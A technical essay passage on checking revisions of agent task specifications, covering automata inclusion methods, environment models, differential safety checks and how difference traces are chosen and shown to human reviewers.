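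Deterministic automata for infinite traces are easier to complement than nondeterministic ones, but harder to build. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* notes that translating LTL into them is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it can take doubly exponential time. For a single comparison, negating the old formula is therefore usually better. A deterministic automaton can still be worth building if a team will compare many revisions with the same old version.

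It also takes much less computation for obligation formulas, which combine "something bad never happens" and "something good happens at some point" using "and", "or" and "not". Both deployment tasks and new ∧ ¬old belong to this class, but G F p and F G p do not. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) gives a faster translation for formulas that can be recognised as obligations from their syntax. It produces deterministic automata with the fewest possible states. In a test on 494 such formulas, with a limit of 60 seconds each, it clearly outperformed the previous version of Spot.

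Spot 2.15 added that translation in April 2026, along with a direct satisfiability test for LTL that can take new ∧ ¬old as its input (Spot, 2026). In that version, the test builds the whole automaton before searching it. Version 2.16, released in September, searches the automaton while building it. It also adds a program that lists accepted lassos within chosen limits on the lengths of the beginning and the loop. The new version can also convert an LTLf formula into an LTL formula that is always an obligation, using an extra fact to mark the steps before the finite trace ends. This lets an infinite-trace tool compare finite-trace tasks on the faster path.

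### When only automata are available

Sometimes the old version exists only as an automaton, drawn by an engineer or learned by a program from recorded runs, so there is no formula to negate. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the usual approach is to check the inclusion L(new) ⊆ L(old), where any counterexample is a newly allowed behaviour. Checking inclusion is PSPACE-complete for Büchi automata, but several methods avoid building the whole complement of the old automaton.

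The antichain method is easiest to understand for finite traces. After each step, a search records one state *q* of the new automaton and the set *S* of all states the old automaton could be in. It has found a trace that only the new automaton accepts when *q* is accepting and no state in *S* is. With *n* old states there can be 2ⁿ sets, but the search can ignore many of them. Suppose two traces lead to the same *q*, one with the set {1} and the other with {1,2}. If the old automaton rejects a continuation from both states 1 and 2, it also rejects it from state 1. So if {1,2} leads to a difference, {1} does too, and the search can discard {1,2}. The sets it keeps for each *q* form an antichain, meaning none contains another.

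Doyen and Raskin extend this to Büchi automata. The states of the complement are pairs of sets with numerical ranks attached, and the complement's construction gives a similar ordering between them. The algorithm stores only the largest elements under this ordering instead of listing every state. It can calculate their predecessors in polynomial time, even when they represent exponentially many states.

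Doyen and Raskin tested the method on random automata with two possible steps, checking whether each automaton accepts every trace. This is the special case of inclusion in which the new version permits all traces. For one setting of the random generator, the method solved at least half of 100 automata with 120 states in under 20 seconds each, whereas an earlier implementation could handle only eight states in that time. With harder settings, the limit fell to 30 states, and in one batch of 50-state automata a single case took 675 seconds when most took less than one. Doyen and Raskin also give an algorithm for general inclusion, but these figures don't measure how well it compares two similar tasks.

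Doveri, Ganty and Mazzocchi (2022), in *FORQ-based Language Inclusion Formal Testing*, reduce inclusion to a finite number of tests on lassos. This is possible because two Büchi automata that differ at all differ on some lasso. Their tool, FORKLIFT, works in four steps:

1. For each accepting state of the new automaton, it generates beginnings that lead to the state and loops that return to it.
2. For each beginning, it records the set of states that the old automaton could have reached. If one set contains another, it discards the beginning with the larger set, because the old automaton has at least as many ways to accept after that beginning.
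3. For each loop, it records which states the old automaton can move between and whether it can pass an accepting state on the way. It discards a loop if another loop offers the old automaton only some of the same moves.
4. It combines the remaining beginnings and loops and checks whether the old automaton accepts each lasso. One rejection gives a difference trace. If the old automaton accepts them all, inclusion holds.

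These comparisons are quasiorders, which work like "less than or equal to" except that two different items can each be less than or equal to the other. Earlier tools compared all loops in the same way, but FORKLIFT considers only moves from states that the old automaton can reach after a particular beginning, which lets it discard more loops. For each accepting state, it compares loops using beginnings whose sets of reachable states are as large as possible. Doveri and colleagues give an example in which using the smallest sets leaves two lassos that both pass the test, although inclusion fails.

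If the new automaton has *m* states and the old one *n*, the running time is at most proportional to the number of possible steps times *m*² times 2 to the power O(*n*²). This bound is worse than the one for complementation, but running times in the experiments were far below it. Since the exponential part depends only on the old automaton, checking for removed behaviours can take much more or less time than checking for new ones.

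Doveri and colleagues ran FORKLIFT and five other tools on 674 pairs of automata, with a limit of 12 hours per pair. Of these, 60 came from a theorem prover, 600 from proofs that programs terminate, and 14 from protocols that keep two processes from using a resource at once. FORKLIFT answered 673, more than any other tool, and solved the last one after a program had simplified the automata. It was also the only tool to finish all the theorem-proving cases. (Spot did not take part in the termination cases, because Doveri and colleagues could not convert them to its input format.)

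The protocol cases are the most similar to a task revision, since one automaton describes a protocol and the other typically describes the same protocol with one condition randomly weakened or strengthened. FORKLIFT and Spot each solved 13 of these 14 cases, and three other tools solved all of them. Inclusion holds in 668 of the experiment's 674 pairs, so the experiment mainly measures how well tools prove that nothing new is allowed and provides little evidence of how quickly they find a difference.

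Spot has included this algorithm since version 2.12 in 2024, but still complements the old automaton unless the user selects the algorithm, which applies only to Büchi automata. Until a correction in June 2025, Spot's function for returning a difference trace could give different traces on different types of computer.

### Looking for a difference at random

IMC², the method of Li and colleagues, looks only for counterexamples. It takes a random walk through the new automaton until the walk forms a lasso, then checks whether the new automaton accepts that lasso and the old one rejects it. If so, the lasso proves that inclusion fails. Otherwise the method tries again, up to

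M = ⌈ln δ / ln(1 − ε)⌉

times. Here ε is the smallest chance per sample of hitting a difference that the user wants to detect, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing it. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 2%, M is 3,911. If all the samples pass, the method answers "included", but this only means that a difference with at least a 0.1% chance per sample would probably have turned up. It gives no such assurance about rarer differences.

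A walk that stops as soon as it revisits a state can miss some differences no matter how many times it is run. In one example from Li and colleagues, such walks produce only two lassos, *a* for ever and *b* for ever, but the counterexample is one *a* followed by *b* for ever, which requires the walk to pass through its first state twice. IMC² therefore lets a walk revisit states up to a chosen limit and stop at random before reaching it. Allowing one extra visit gives each sample a one in eight chance of finding the counterexample, so the chance that 50 samples all miss it is below 0.2%. A limit large enough for every case would be extremely high, but Li and colleagues found that small limits usually worked well.

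The main experiment compared IMC² with Spot and with RABIT, a specialised inclusion checker, on 16,000 pairs of random automata. The automata had 10 to 250 states and 2 to 20 possible steps, and the time limit was five minutes per pair. Spot and RABIT read different file formats, so the experiment ran IMC² once in each.

| Method | "Not included" | "Included" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 10,230 | 1,803 | 3,967 |
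| IMC², same format as Spot | 13,371 | 2,497 | 132 |
| RABIT | 12,481 | 2,205 | 1,314 |
| IMC², same format as RABIT | 13,490 | 2,501 | 9 |

IMC² wrongly answered "included" in five cases in one format and 45 in the other. This error rate is low, but random automata suit the method because most pairs differ, often in ways that sampling finds easily, and the automata have little regular structure for the other tools to exploit. A revised task may differ from the old one only in rare behaviours. If a random walk has to choose the right one of four transitions ten times in a row, its chance of success is about one in a million, and 3,911 samples will miss the difference more than 99% of the time.

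### Which method to use

For LTLf formulas, the progression search is a good first choice because it can find a short difference trace and stop before either DFA is complete. Compact DFAs are likely to work better if the formulas contain many facts, or if the team will compare the same old version with several revisions. If they finish, both methods can prove whether the new version allows any new behaviours.

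For LTL formulas, the comparison should test new ∧ ¬old and old ∧ ¬new for satisfiability. This applies even if the formulas have already been translated into automata, because negating the original formula avoids complementing an automaton. Even mature software needs checking. In December 2025, Spot (2025) fixed an 11-year-old bug that could make its formula filter report false equivalences.

A program can compare two deterministic reward machines without constructing a complement. It runs both machines on the same steps and searches the pairs of states for a step at which their rewards differ. Machines with 10 and 12 states have at most 120 pairs, so a shortest trace that separates them has at most 120 steps. This search shows whether the machines are equivalent, but not whether one is looser, because each machine assigns exactly one sequence of rewards to every trace. Finding newly permitted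 behaviours requires fixing which rewards count as success and then applying the product construction to the resulting DFAs.

For nondeterministic Büchi automata, a few seconds of random sampling is a sensible first step, since any difference it finds is real. If it finds none, an exact inclusion checker is needed to determine whether one exists. FORKLIFT's algorithm is a reasonable choice when the automata are large and the revision probably allows nothing new, and simplifying both automata first can help a great deal. Nondeterministic automata over finite traces are simpler, and the antichain search on sets of states is usually enough.

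## Limiting the comparison to what can happen and checking it for safety

The searches described so far treat every trace as possible. An agent's environment rules out many traces, and a difference between the specifications that appears only on those traces cannot change what the agent does. Suppose the deployment platform locks the deploy command until a human approves. The edit from (¬d U a) ∧ F d to F a ∧ F d newly allows about a third of all conceivable long traces. But each of these has a deployment before the first approval, which the platform blocks, so the edit changes nothing on this platform.

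### Removing what the environment cannot produce

The set worth examining is therefore

L(E) ∩ (L(new) \ L(old)),

where E is the environment model. To compute it, the search runs E in step with the two automata and follows only the steps that E allows. The locked platform needs two states. From "locked", ∅ leaves the lock in place, {a} and {a,d} release it, and {d} is impossible. From "unlocked", all four steps are possible. The search starts in (locked, waiting, neither) and reaches only two other combinations, (unlocked, approved, approval only) and (unlocked, done, both). It never reaches the accepting pair (failed, both), because every route there needs a deployment while the lock is on. The difference is empty.

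Roy and Huang define two LTLf formulas as equivalent relative to an environment if no feasible trace satisfies one and violates the other. Their test looks for such a trace by searching triples of an environment state and two progressed formulas. There are finitely many triples, so a complete search finds such a trace whenever one exists. For a revision, searching separately for newly allowed and newly forbidden traces is better, because the environment can change how the revision is classified. F a ∧ F d ∧ G ¬(a ∧ d) is incomparable with the old task over all traces, but it is a tightening on the locked platform, where none of the traces it newly allows is feasible.

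The effect can be large. In Roy and Huang's four simulated environments, the learner discarded about 300 candidate formulas per run because they were equivalent to its current hypothesis, compared with 12 to 20 on unrestricted traces. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different target formulas. One cause appears in their office world, where a formula requiring the robot to start in a labelled cell is equivalent to "false" because the robot never starts in one.

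The search for a difference trace has to include the environment's constraints. Computing one trace first and checking its feasibility afterwards is not enough, because a longer trace may be feasible even if the shortest is not. For example, if the platform accepts no approvals in the step right after a deployment, {d};{a} is impossible but {d};∅;{a} can still occur.

Sampling feasible traces can also miss disagreements between formulas. When Roy and Huang let their learner stop after comparing only three candidates per round, it settled on a wrong formula in 135 environment runs. Testing 60 random feasible traces per run exposed 3 of these errors, and testing 300 exposed 21. On unrestricted traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 errors. Random behaviour in an environment rarely gets far enough to show a disagreement, and some of the formulas differed only on feasible traces of 14 to 26 steps. A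 search that stops at a fixed length can miss such disagreements too, so their implementation reports no answer when it reaches its limit of 30 actions.

For infinite traces, the search combines E with the automaton for new ∧ ¬old and looks for a lasso that E can produce. A plain transition system can't express every useful fact about such traces. A counter in the model can limit a server to three failures, which rules out the lasso in which it goes down and recovers forever. But no finite transition system can allow any finite number of failures while ruling out infinitely many. A run with enough failures must visit some state twice with a failure in between, and it can then repeat that loop forever. The modeller has to add this restriction as a separate formula.

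### Checking only the newly allowed behaviours

Once the infeasible traces are gone, the safety check can concentrate on what is left. Let S be the set of traces that satisfy the safety invariant, and suppose that every feasible trace the old task permits is safe:

L(E) ∩ L(old) ⊆ S.

Then every feasible trace that the new task permits is safe if and only if every feasible trace in new minus old is safe.

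The proof splits the new task's feasible traces into those the old task also permits and those it doesn't:

L(E) ∩ L(new) = (L(E) ∩ L(new) ∩ L(old)) ∪ (L(E) ∩ (L(new) \ L(old))).

The first part lies inside L(E) ∩ L(old), so the old result already covers it. If the second part is also safe, so is the whole. Conversely, if the whole is safe, so is the second part, because it is a subset of the whole. The argument uses only sets, so it works for both finite and infinite traces.

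The result depends on three conditions, and each can fail without any sign in the difference itself.

- **The environment model is the same.** Suppose that approvals stop creating backups in the same week that the editor rewrites the old task as ¬d U (a ∧ F d), which is equivalent. The difference is empty and the check passes. But the agent can now get approval and deploy without a backup, under either wording.
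- **The invariant is the same.** If the team tightens it to forbid approving and deploying in one step, {a,b,d} becomes unsafe. Both versions permit that trace, so a check of the difference never looks at it.
- **The old proof is valid, and it answers the permission question.** A proof that one particular controller behaved safely is not enough, nor is a test of a thousand runs.

Only the conclusion that the new task is safe depends on these conditions. An unsafe feasible trace in the difference is a genuine counterexample whether or not anyone verified the old task correctly. If there is no old proof, a check that finds no such trace still shows that the edit adds no unsafe behaviour, although the new task may still allow unsafe behaviour that the old one allowed.

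Any set that contains all of new minus old and nothing outside the new task gives the same answer as the exact difference, since any extra traces are ones the old task also permits. This helps when the exact difference would take too long to compute.

If the lock is replaced with an environment in which the first approval creates the backup, the old task is safe. Every newly allowed trace has a deployment before the first approval, when *b* is still false, so every newly allowed feasible trace violates G(d → b). The shortest is {d};{a}, or {d};{a,b} with the backup written out. The violation occurs at the first step, but {d} alone is not a counterexample to the permission question, because neither version permits an agent to deploy and stop there.

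This environment places no limit on when approvals and deployments happen, so all the newly allowed traces counted earlier are feasible, and all are unsafe. They make up 70 of the 225 four-step traces that the new task permits. If the platform has both the lock and the backup, none of them can occur and the new task is safe.

### Whether this is cheaper than checking everything

In the example, checking only the difference takes slightly more computation than checking the whole new task, at least at first, although one might expect it to take less.

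A full recheck combines the new task's automaton with the environment and leaves out the old task's automaton. Because an invariant concerns single steps, the search needs no record of past violations. It looks for an unsafe step from a reachable state, after which the agent can still complete the task. The differential search adds the old automaton and also requires that the old task reject the completed trace.

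| Search | Combinations of task states | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Full recheck of the new task | neither; approval only; deployment only; both | 4 |
| Differential product | (waiting, neither); (approved, approval only); (done, both); (failed, deployment only); (failed, both) | 5 |
| Differential product after removing states that cannot lead to a difference | (waiting, neither); (failed, deployment only); (failed, both) | 3 |

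Each row includes the environment, but it adds no further combinations here because the backup exists exactly when an approval has happened. (A program that stores a "violated" flag in each state would need five states for the full recheck too.)

Before any states are discarded, the differential product is at least as large as the full recheck. Any trace that leads the full recheck to a new state also leads the old automaton to some state, so each state of the full recheck corresponds to at least one state of the differential product. All the saving therefore comes from discarding states. In the example, once approval has come first, both versions require the same thing from then on, so the search can drop that branch.

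It therefore makes sense to discard states before adding the environment, which is usually the largest component. Suppose both tasks have 50-state automata and the environment has a million states. A full recheck visits at most 50 million combinations, while a differential check that discards nothing visits up to 2.5 billion. There are at most 2,500 pairs of task states, so a program can very quickly compute them all and remove those that cannot lead to a difference. If 10 pairs remain, the search with the environment visits at most 10 million combinations, but if 100 remain, it visits up to 100 million, twice as many as the full recheck. By these worst-case bounds, the differential check visits fewer combinations than the full recheck when fewer pairs remain than the new automaton has states.

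A narrow edit to a long task often meets that test, but a rewrite that loosens the task in many places probably doesn't. With infinite traces, building the difference also takes the extra work of negating the old formula, which a full recheck avoids. If the environment is small, a full recheck may take less time than building the difference.

Results are similarly mixed for ordinary software. Jakobs and Pollandt (2023), in *Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions (Technical Report)*, run an old and a new C program side by side and track which variables may have different values because of the edit. Their tool marks the points after which the new program might fail an assertion that the old one would pass. A backward search keeps the points that can reach a marked point, and the verifier skips the other paths. The remaining paths overestimate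 the difference between the programs in the way described above.

They tested this on 14,362 pairs of programs with three verifiers. In about 40% of cases, the method was faster overall than verifying the whole new program. In about 20% more, the verifier finished sooner, but computing the difference took longer than the time saved. Results differed sharply between kinds of program. On one set of artificially combined programs, the verifier CPAchecker proved none of the 1,700 correct ones by itself and 671 with the difference. On revisions of Linux device drivers, it proved 3,931 of 3,936 by itself and only 3,618 with the difference, mainly because the program that computes the difference ran out of time. The device drivers are the more realistic set, and verifying them in full was already easy.

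A more precise difference is sometimes worth the extra analysis. By following data dependencies, Jakobs and Pollandt's method ruled out new violations for 1,676 pairs before the verifier ran, while a method that compared only program text did so for 75.

### How long a feasible difference can be between reward machines

Feasibility also matters when comparing reward machines. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car must stop at intersections on ordinary roads but not on priority roads. Their method learned a reward machine that differs from the true one but gives the same rewards on every sequence of facts the car can produce. Xu and colleagues call such sequences attainable, meaning that some series of moves with non-zero probability generates them.

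They also prove how far one may have to look. The environment is a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. If it has |M| states, and two reward machines with |A₁| and |A₂| states disagree on any attainable sequence, then they disagree on one of length at most

2^|M| × (|A₁| + |A₂| + 2) − 1.

The bound is exponential because the proof converts the environment into a DFA over facts, which can have 2^|M| states. This conversion is needed because several environment states can produce the same facts. The proof then combines this DFA with the one for each reward machine and applies the standard result that if two DFAs differ on any trace, they differ on one shorter than the sum of their sizes. Xu and colleagues' guarantee of finding the best policy requires training episodes at least as long as the bound. *Reinforcement Learning with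 Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses a bound of the same form for machines whose rewards are random.

A comparison of two known machines can do much better. It doesn't need a DFA for the environment, because one run that exposes a disagreement is enough. The search can store the actual environment state along with the state of each machine. A shortest run to a disagreement never visits the same triple twice, so it has at most |M| × |A₁| × |A₂| steps. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, remove cycles in this way to work out how much of an expert's behaviour a learner must observe, and their bound is |M| × *u*² for machines with at most *u* states.

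The product bound is much smaller than the exponential bound unless the environment is tiny. In Xu and colleagues' office world, which has 108 cells, the exponential bound for two machines with four states each is about 3 × 10³³ steps, and the product bound is 1,728. Their training episodes there stopped at 1,000 steps, and the method still found the best policy. For machines with 10 and 12 states, the exponential bound is smaller in an environment of three states (191 steps against 360) but larger in one of five (767 against 600).

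Real differences tend to appear well before either limit. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-cell grid, with a four-state reward machine, the bound of Shehab and colleagues is 256, but sequences of six facts were enough to recover the machine. The layout also matters. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the shortest sequence leading to one of the machine's states grew from three facts to five.

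### When the environment model is incomplete

Everything in this section depends on E. If E allows steps that never happen, the comparison reports differences that don't matter, and someone wastes time on them. If E leaves out steps that do happen, the comparison misses real differences.

Suppose the locked platform has a maintenance command that deploys without releasing the lock, and nobody put it in the model. The comparison finds no difference, and the safety check passes. Yet the old task forbade an agent to use the command before approval, while the new one lets it use the command, deploy without a backup and collect approval afterwards. The task and the lock both guarded against deployment before approval, but after the edit only the lock does. I would therefore always keep the unfiltered difference alongside the filtered one.

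 The traces that filtering removed are precisely the ones that the platform alone now prevents.

One way to measure this dependence is to add the missing behaviour on purpose. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of deviations from the environment model under which it still satisfies its safety property, and proposes comparing designs by their robustness. Two versions of a task can be compared in the same way. With both the lock and the backup in the model, the old and new deployment tasks are both safe. Adding a transition that allows deployment while the lock is on makes only the new task unsafe. Adding a different transition, in which an approval fails to create a backup, makes both unsafe.

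Choosing which transitions to add is difficult. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, study a small factory cell with one machine and a buffer that holds one part. Even this model has 101 possible extra transitions, which form 2¹⁰¹ sets, and most of these sets make no physical sense. They used a language model to propose plausible faults, which left 18 transitions, and then checked every combination of those exactly. The controller tolerated 15 of the 18 together. It didn't tolerate a failed unloading, for example, where the part stays in the buffer, the controller treats it as gone, and the next part causes an overflow. The exact check covers only the faults on the list, so any fault the language model misses remains untested.

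Testing the environment model against recorded runs gives less assurance than it seems to, because the runs may not include situations where a rare rule applies. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write the rules of games as code, and accepted the code if it predicted every step of a sample of random games. If a rule comes into play in a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that all *N* sampled games miss it is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For a rule that comes into play in 2.5% of games, this chance is 36% with 40 games and about 8% with 100.

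In one board game, a tiebreak rule was this rare in random play but decided about half of the games between competent players. Code without the rule could get a perfect score on the test, but a program that planned with that code won 40% of its games, compared with about 50% for one that used the correct rules. The language models did not discover the missing rule when given more example games, although they encoded it correctly when told about it. An agent that searches for ways to complete its task is more like the competent player than the random one, so it may find the maintenance command even if no recorded run used it.

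Aguilar Martín built another game to show the problem. In it, replacing one of 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner was enough to expose the faulty code. A similar test suits a revised task. The model's accuracy matters most for the difference traces it rules out as impossible, and there is usually a short one to start with. On a test copy of the platform, someone can try every available route to deploying before approval and see whether the lock prevents it.

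## Choosing and reading the example traces

A comparison can produce far more traces than the person approving the revision can reasonably read. The deployment edit newly allows 310 five-step traces, and in all of them the agent deploys before anyone has approved. The two-step trace {d};{a} shows this fault just as well. Another edit might allow as many traces for three unrelated reasons, and a single trace would then show only one of them.

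### What a reviewer needs to see

A good difference trace is short, because the reviewer has to consider every extra step as a possible cause. It is also feasible in the agent's environment and lists the facts in the safety invariant. For example, a reviewer can see from {d};{a,b}, but not from {d};{a}, that no backup existed when the agent deployed.

The trace is also easier to understand beside a similar one that the old version allowed. Which one is closest depends on what counts as a change. If a change means adding or deleting one fact at one step, the closest match to {d};{a} is {a,d};{a}, which is one change away, while {a};{d} is four changes away. If swapping two neighbouring steps also counts as one change, {a};{d} is equally close. I would show {a};{d} first, since it differs only in the order of events. I would add {a,d};{a} for a reviewer who doesn't know that the old task accepts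 an approval given in the same step as the deployment.

### One trace for each cause

Software engineers faced the problem of choosing examples when they began to compare diagrams by meaning. In their manifesto, Maoz and colleagues call an instance of one model that is not an instance of the other a "diff witness", and they leave open how to pick the most interesting witnesses. Even one witness can reveal something unexpected. In one of their examples, a revision makes managers a kind of employee, and the tool returns a manager who manages herself, so the engineers have to ask whether the company wants to allow that.

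The manifesto's tool skips any trace that begins with a shorter difference trace. This rule removes eight of the 14 three-step traces that the deployment edit newly allows. The other six, such as ∅;{d};{a} and {d};{d};{a}, still contain padding. A program can remove it by following the trace through the product automaton and cutting every stretch that returns to a state already visited, then deleting any fact that the difference does not depend on. This shrinks all 14 traces to {d};{a}. If the environment matters, the product has to include it, because a cut could otherwise produce an infeasible trace.

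*Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) divides the witnesses into classes and shows one from each. Two versions of a ticket-reservation workflow differed on 72 traces, because the number of tickets could vary and three actions could happen in any order. Grouping the traces by their ordered list of actions left six classes, and grouping them by their set of actions left one. The tool avoids listing all 72 traces first by moving sets of states forward together and splitting a set only where different actions are possible. For class diagrams, it finds one witness, adds a constraint that rules out the witness's whole class, and searches again. This method also works for temporal logic if a formula can describe the class.

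Grouping by the set of actions is risky when the task depends on the order of actions. Suppose the old task required both an approval and a test before deployment, and the new one also allows "approve, deploy, test" and "deploy, approve, test". The reviewer would see only one of these traces, and might not learn that approval can now come after deployment.

Maoz and colleagues also suggest grouping witnesses by the textual edits responsible for them, but leave this for future work. It is fairly easy to do for formulas. Suppose the editor makes two changes to the deployment task at once, dropping the order and letting the emergency flag *e* replace an approval:

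F (a ∨ e) ∧ F d.

The flag edit alone would give (¬d U (a ∨ e)) ∧ F d, and the order edit alone would give F a ∧ F d. The newly allowed traces fall into four groups, depending on which of these two intermediate versions they satisfy. There are 17 newly allowed two-step traces over three facts.

| Edits that allow the trace | Shortest example | Two-step traces |
|---|---|---|
| The flag edit, but not the order edit | {d,e} | 7 |
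| The order edit, but not the flag edit | {d};{a} | 4 |
| Either edit alone | {d,e};{a} | 4 |
| Only the two edits together | {d};{e} | 2 |

A search for the shortest difference trace returns {d,e}, an emergency deployment, which is probably what the editor wanted. The trace in the last row is much worse, because the agent deploys with no approval and no emergency, and a flag raised afterwards makes the run count as a success. Neither edit allows this alone, so a reviewer who considers the edits one at a time could accept both and miss this behaviour. With *n* edits there are 2ⁿ combinations, so for a long list it makes sense to check each edit alone first and then look at any traces that remain unexplained.

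### Traces that correct a formula

In NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues use difference traces to improve translations from English before anyone adopts them. The candidate formulas come from four generators, which are two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each at a low and a high setting for randomness. For each candidate formula with language Lᵢ, the program builds two difference automata, which accept

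Uᵢ = Lᵢ \ (union of the other candidates' languages)

Vᵢ = (union of the other candidates' languages) \ Lᵢ.

Uᵢ contains the traces that only candidate *i* permits, and Vᵢ contains the traces that *i* forbids but at least one other candidate permits. With two candidates, Uᵢ and Vᵢ are the two set differences between their languages.

On the standard benchmarks, the program lists each automaton's accepted traces of up to five steps and keeps at most five of these traces. An optimisation solver finds the selection that uses the most transitions in the automaton. This suits an automatic judge better than a person, because waiting steps also count towards coverage. If steps with the same effect share a transition, the single trace ∅;{d};∅;{a};∅ covers every route to the deployment difference, but three of its five steps are unnecessary waiting.

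Language-model judges then describe each trace and decide by majority whether it fits the English text. In the experiments, Kimi K2.5 was the only judge. If a trace in Uᵢ doesn't fit, the generator should exclude it, and if a trace in Vᵢ does fit, the generator should allow it. Each generator receives these verdicts and the reasons for them, as well as all the candidates with their sources removed, and tries again. The loop ends when all candidates are equivalent, or earlier if at least three need few corrections and the most central of them is close to another. If all four generators make the same mistake, there are no difference traces, so the loop ends with a wrong formula. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because they found shared errors much rarer than shared correct answers.

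NeuroSTAR's headline gain of 8 to 18 percentage points is over AdaRule, an earlier method that learns translation rules from examples, on two benchmarks without ambiguous requirements. Its advantage over simply prompting the same models with the same number of examples was only about three points.

| Unambiguous benchmark | AdaRule | Prompting alone | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 88.1% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
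| Synthetic patterns | 81.6% | 97.4% | 100% |

NeuroSTAR scored slightly below plain prompting on the synthetic set with the ambiguous requirements included (75.8% against 76.5%). Many of those requirements are ambiguous about order. For example, "First go to A, then to B" may or may not forbid a visit to B before A, and the deployment edit removed this same distinction.

Saha and colleagues also tried NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words and have no reference formulas. The generators converged on 107 of them, and one of the resulting formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, the team took a shortest trace that violates the formula and judged whether it also breaks the law. The trace broke the law in 89 cases (84%). A correct formula must pass this test, but a formula that forbids too little can also pass. For example, one law lists several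 kinds of aggressive driving, but NeuroSTAR's formula only forbade a single fact called "aggressive driving".

### Traces as questions

Difference traces may also convince a reviewer that neither version is right. The learner of Roy and Huang suggests what to do then, because it finds the intended formula from yes-or-no answers about traces. It needs a teacher, someone who can tell whether a trace is acceptable but need not know any logic. The learner works as follows:

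1. It asks the teacher to label ten initial traces, then lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels.
2. It takes a smallest such formula as its hypothesis, picks a rival from the list, and looks for a trace on which the two disagree.
3. If it finds one, it asks the teacher whether the trace is acceptable. The answer eliminates either the hypothesis or the rival, along with every other formula that gives the wrong verdict.
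4. If no trace separates the two, it discards the rival without asking anything.
5. It repeats this until no rivals remain.

In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The learner's current hypothesis requires only that a delivery come at some step after each pickup. The learner presents the trace {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} to the user, whose rejection rules out that hypothesis.

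Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas, 20 over unrestricted traces and 16 in simulated environments, with five random seeds each. When the learner compared all rivals, it identified every target in every run. After the initial ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 queries over unrestricted traces and 2.5 in environments, even though the list could contain millions of formulas. The average total over unrestricted traces rose from 10.6 queries for the smallest targets to 20.9 for the largest.

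When the learner considers only three rivals per round, its success depends on how it chooses them. Over unrestricted traces, it succeeded in only 64 of 100 runs when it started with the rivals closest in behaviour to its hypothesis, because many of these were the same formula written differently. It succeeded in all 100 when it preferred traces that split the remaining formulas most evenly. The even split was also the best choice in environments, although it succeeded in just 64 of 80 runs there. A team choosing among eight proposed revisions could likewise start by discussing a trace that four of them allow and four forbid.

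The learner can also ask what kind of fault a trace shows, such as a missing event or a wrong order. Correct answers reduced the number of queries by up to 16% when the learner used them to narrow its search. Incorrect answers lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74% when used to narrow the search, but did no harm when used only to rank the rivals.

These results are for a simulated teacher, a program that labelled each trace by evaluating the target formula and so never made a mistake. A person will sometimes mislabel a trace, and a single wrong label permanently removes the right formula from the list. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users and unreliable labels to future work. The learner also had the size of the target formula to within one symbol, which a real user could not provide.

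### How well people read formulas and traces

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Writing formulas was hardest. Students got 47% of their translations from English into LTL wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong. When translating from LTL into English, students got 23% to 24% wrong and researchers 15%.

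People did better when they only had to decide whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. Of 728 such answers, 82 (11%) showed a misconception, and researchers gave only four of those 82. The three tasks used different questions, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but they support showing a reviewer traces as well as formulas.

Almost half of the 82 errors came from the belief that "until" doesn't require its second part ever to happen. Some people also misread a translation task, assuming that a light had to blink forever. Greenman and colleagues suspect that asking for one satisfying and one violating trace might have prevented this, which is a reason to show traces in pairs.

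When Greenman and colleagues wrote traces as sets of letters, 13 responses showed confusion about the notation, and later rounds used pictures with labelled arrows. A reviewer should therefore see something like "Step 1: deployment, no approval, no backup. Step 2: approval, backup created" instead of {d};{a,b}.

Approving a revision also differs from the tasks in this study, because the software has already determined which formula the trace satisfies and the reviewer has to decide whether the behaviour should be allowed. An experiment on approving revisions could borrow the design of *STL* (2023), which asked people whether a specification would always produce winning robot plans in a game of capture the flag. It gave them practice questions with feedback, presented specifications in three formats, and measured accuracy and confidence. The new experiment could give people a mixture of harmless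 and harmful edits, show difference traces to only half of the participants, and count how many harmful edits each group approves.

### Measuring the size of a change

Reviewers may also want to know how large the change is. In the deployment example, 2 of the 9 two-step traces that the new version permits are new, as are 14 of the 49 three-step traces. At length *n*, the new version permits

4ⁿ − 2 × 2ⁿ + 1

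traces, which is all of them minus those with no approval and those with no deployment, plus the one with neither, which has been subtracted twice. Of these,

(4ⁿ − 1)/3 − (2ⁿ − 1)

are new, so the share tends to one third.

The Jaccard distance extends this to revisions that also remove behaviour. It divides the number of traces that exactly one version permits by the number that at least one permits. The deployment edit only adds traces, so its distance at length three is the 14 added traces divided by the 49 that the new version permits, or about 0.29. For the incomparable revision F a ∧ F d ∧ G ¬(a ∧ d), at least one version permits eight two-step traces. The revision adds one of these and removes six, so its distance is 7/8.

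Saha and colleagues count all traces up to a maximum length, which gives a distance of 16/59 for the deployment edit on traces of up to three steps. They raise the limit until the distance stops changing much, because different formulas can look similar on very short traces. By this measure, the first translations from their generators were on average 0.04 apart for short robot instructions and 0.47 apart for the driving laws.

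For some pairs of specifications, the distance at each length does not converge as the length grows. For example, if the old version allows every trace and the new one allows only those of even length, the distance alternates between 0 and 1. *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (2016) therefore introduces a Cesàro version, which averages the distance over the lengths, and proves that it is always well defined. In the example above, the average tends to one half.

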